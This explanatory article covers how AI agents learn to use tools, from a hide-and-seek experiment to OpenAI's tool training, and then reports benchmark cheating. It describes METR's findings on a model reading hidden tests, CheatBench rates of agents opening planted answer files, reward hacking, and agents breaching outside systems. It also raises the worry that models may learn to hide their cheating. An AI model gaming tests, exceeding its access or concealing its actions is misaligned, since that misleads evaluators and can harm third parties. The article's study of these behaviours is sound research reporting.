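Both players run on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. One hider prepares the scene, then hands control to one seeker. Each player sees the arena through a first-person camera. A neural network creates the camera images by turning the simulator's bare geometry into realistic pictures. The players receive no coordinates and don't see each other's images. They act by writing short Python programs that move them or handle objects.

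The model's weights stay fixed during this process. The players learn through written notes, called playbooks, which start out empty. After each round of five games, the hider and the seeker each review their own programs and images for failures and add short files to their playbooks, with one lesson per file. The players in the next round receive these files and decide which ones apply.

The hiders built a shelter out of panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and the seekers crossed walls with a ramp by round 10 (at most 50 games). In one game, a seeker jumped from the ramp and fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. The record of the 2019 run contains no similar quick correction.

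In their abstract, the MirroS researchers call the result a "substantial gain in learning efficiency" over conventional reinforcement learning. The difference between 20 games and 25 million is a factor of more than a million, but as the researchers later acknowledge, it isn't a direct ratio of sample efficiency. OpenAI's agents started from random weights and had to discover that a box blocks the view. GPT-6 Astra had already learned about barriers and ramps in pretraining and had probably read about the 2019 study, which the press covered widely. It mainly had to learn practical details, such as how far from the wall to put the ramp.

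*AgentGarten* also describes only one recorded run of hide-and-seek and gives no success rates for shelters or ramps. It doesn't compare its agents with ones that start every round with an empty playbook, so it isn't clear how much the notes helped. Some agents might have used a ramp within 50 games without them.

The researchers' other experiments show how misleading a single game can be. They tried the same method in four other simulated worlds, with one attempt per round. In one, an agent driving a wheel loader has to move rocks and then park. It scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 over four rounds. If the researchers had stopped after the second round, the notes would have seemed to make the agent worse.

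The instructions may have helped too. Each world has a task file that gives the goal, actions and limits, but no solution. The wheel loader file says the agent may push a rock instead of carrying it. *AgentGarten* reprints the files for the four other worlds but not the one for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether that file suggested uses for panels or ramps.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about tool training

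It is harder to find out how released models learned to use tools. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it trained its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to use tools through reinforcement learning, and that this taught them both how and when to use them. The models can search the web, run Python, generate images, and zoom in on or rotate a picture while reasoning about it. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems on AIME 2025 and o3 solved 98.4%.

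OpenAI's announcement doesn't list the terms of the reward or the tasks used in training. In the models' system card, a document about their safety and training, OpenAI makes only general points, such as saying that the models learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. TechTalks' *What to know about o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's new reasoning models* (2025) noted that OpenAI had mentioned the importance of reinforcement learning but given no details about the training data.

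At least three of the rewards in the open experiments would fit OpenAI's description:

- a reward for correct answers alone, as in ToRL
- an added bonus for tool calls on questions that seem to need them, as in Mao and colleagues' work
- credit for matching a known correct call, as in Qian and colleagues' work

A model trained with any of these could learn both how and when to use a tool, but its tool use would be emergent only with the first. OpenAI also writes that the models produce answers in the right format, typically in under a minute. If the reward depended on speed, it would have discouraged slow tool calls even without a term for tool use.

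The open experiments can't show which reward OpenAI used, since a reward for correct answers increased tool use in ToRL but not in Dong and colleagues' vision-language model. OpenAI may have given o3 demonstrations or a reward for using image tools. Or o3 may have been capable enough to succeed in its early attempts with these tools, in which case a reward for correct answers could have been sufficient. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what reward OpenAI used and how often the model called tools before reinforcement learning.

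### Answer keys and scoring code

Models can also use tools to find information that their designers never meant them to use. OpenAI notes that o3 and o4-mini sometimes found the exact answers to a test online when they were allowed to browse the web. OpenAI therefore blocked some websites, had another model check every attempt for pages whose main purpose was to give the answer, and counted attempts that relied on such pages as wrong.

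A leaked answer key or a test's scoring code counts as a tool whether or not the designers approve of its use, just like the boxes that seekers surfed on.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, detected so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's abilities reliably. In one software task, the model obtained information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts both as cheating. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

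METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes this as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how one counts the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
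|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. To see why the way cheating is counted can matter so much, suppose a model attempts ten day-long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on the other five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it is shorter than a day under the first two methods and longer than a day under the third.

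None of these methods measures what the model could do without cheating. It might have solved some of the tasks honestly, so counting those it cheated on as failures may underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer tasks to its tests, which should help it measure longer time horizons, but it will still have to decide how to count cheating.

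OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI has also acknowledged the behaviour. Its system card reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks", as quoted in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

### Planting the objects on purpose

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models use such objects, which METR's tests weren't designed to do. Each assignment implies that the agent should do its own work, but the researchers plant a clue that leads to a shortcut. For example, an agent has to work out where someone took a photograph, and the image file contains a pointer to another file with the coordinates. Trying to open that second file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer doesn't.

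The cheating score, averaged over ten task categories, ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Astra scored 47%. One of the ten categories measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards the user's opinion, which doesn't involve tools. The next table shows four categories that involve an object, and includes GPT-5, an older OpenAI model.

| Assignment | Planted object | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
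|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story for an interviewer | Another candidate's story | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Design a protein for a manager's assessment | A colleague's designs | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Prepare work for a client | A competitor's finished work | 30% | 55% | 0% |
| Draw a picture for a competition | The hidden scoring criteria | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Phan and colleagues conclude that older models find fewer of the clues and also cheat less often when they do find one. This isn't true of every task in the table, since GPT-5 read the other candidate's story far more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The comparison between older and newer models also uses only 11 to 20 attempts per task, so one attempt can change a rate by five points or more.

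A code interpreter can also be an unintended object. In one category, an interviewer asks the agent to do a calculation, such as factoring a large number, without using code. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every attempt in this category, either by running code anyway or by reading a planted answer key. In ToRL, by contrast, the researchers hoped to see code used for calculations.

These rates come from tests with planted shortcuts, so they don't show how often models cheat in ordinary tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or altered tests. That figure isn't directly comparable with the *CheatBench* rates, because *CheatBench* also counts failed attempts to cheat. As Phan and colleagues point out, a low score on *CheatBench* means only that a model didn't take the opportunities they had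 planted, not that it is honest.

### Where the behaviour could have come from

A task reward could teach a model to use the code that scores it. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the model's program passes all the tests. A model that alters the tests gets the same reward as one that writes a correct program, so training would reinforce both behaviors. Altering the tests would be emergent tool use in the strict sense, because the reward has no term for editing the test files.

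An experiment cited by Phan and colleagues gives this explanation some support. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in deliberately vulnerable environments, and the resulting agents attacked other organizations' systems in simulated tests to obtain higher rewards. This shows that training can produce such behaviour when the environment rewards it. Outsiders don't know how often cheating earned a reward in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol or any other released model, so the experiment doesn't establish that those models learned it this way.

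Similar behaviour has occurred outside simulated tests. According to Phan and colleagues, agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company, Hugging Face. In August 2026, OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

The harness, the software that connects a model to its files and tools, also strongly affects how often the model cheats. Phan and colleagues tested six models with two kinds of harness. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 42% of attempts with Meta's own harness and 97% with a general-purpose one. Its training was the same in both cases, so training alone doesn't determine how often it cheats. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, but its rate fell from 90% to 50% in mathematics and rose from 25% to 58% in board games.

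The wording of a task also affects how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task to ask agents to show their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating too, but did not reliably prevent it. METR also thinks its prompts and task wording may have influenced the cheating rate it observed.

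Pretraining could also contribute, since a model that has read about software tests and leaked exam answers doesn't need reinforcement learning to recognize an answer key. Some models may also have been penalized for cheating, which could explain a low score like Claude Opus 5.5's. But developers can penalize only the cheating they detect, so the penalty might instead teach a model to hide its cheating. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

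METR reports that OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. This reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its plans there, so the text may help investigators understand why it used an object. But the text isn't always a reliable guide to what the model will do. In the protein task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, then opened the file in its next action.

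According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, which is reward hacking. Addressing the reviewers is closer to emergent tool use, but only if no part of the reward referred to them, which can't be checked without the full reward.

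Developers could investigate the origin of such behaviour with records they already have. They could run the same tests, with the same harness and prompts, on versions of a model saved before, during and after reinforcement learning. They could also search the training attempts for any that earned a reward by using an answer key or scoring code. If cheating became more common after many such attempts, the task reward would be a likely cause. If the model cheated just as often before reinforcement learning, its earlier training or the tests would be a more likely cause.
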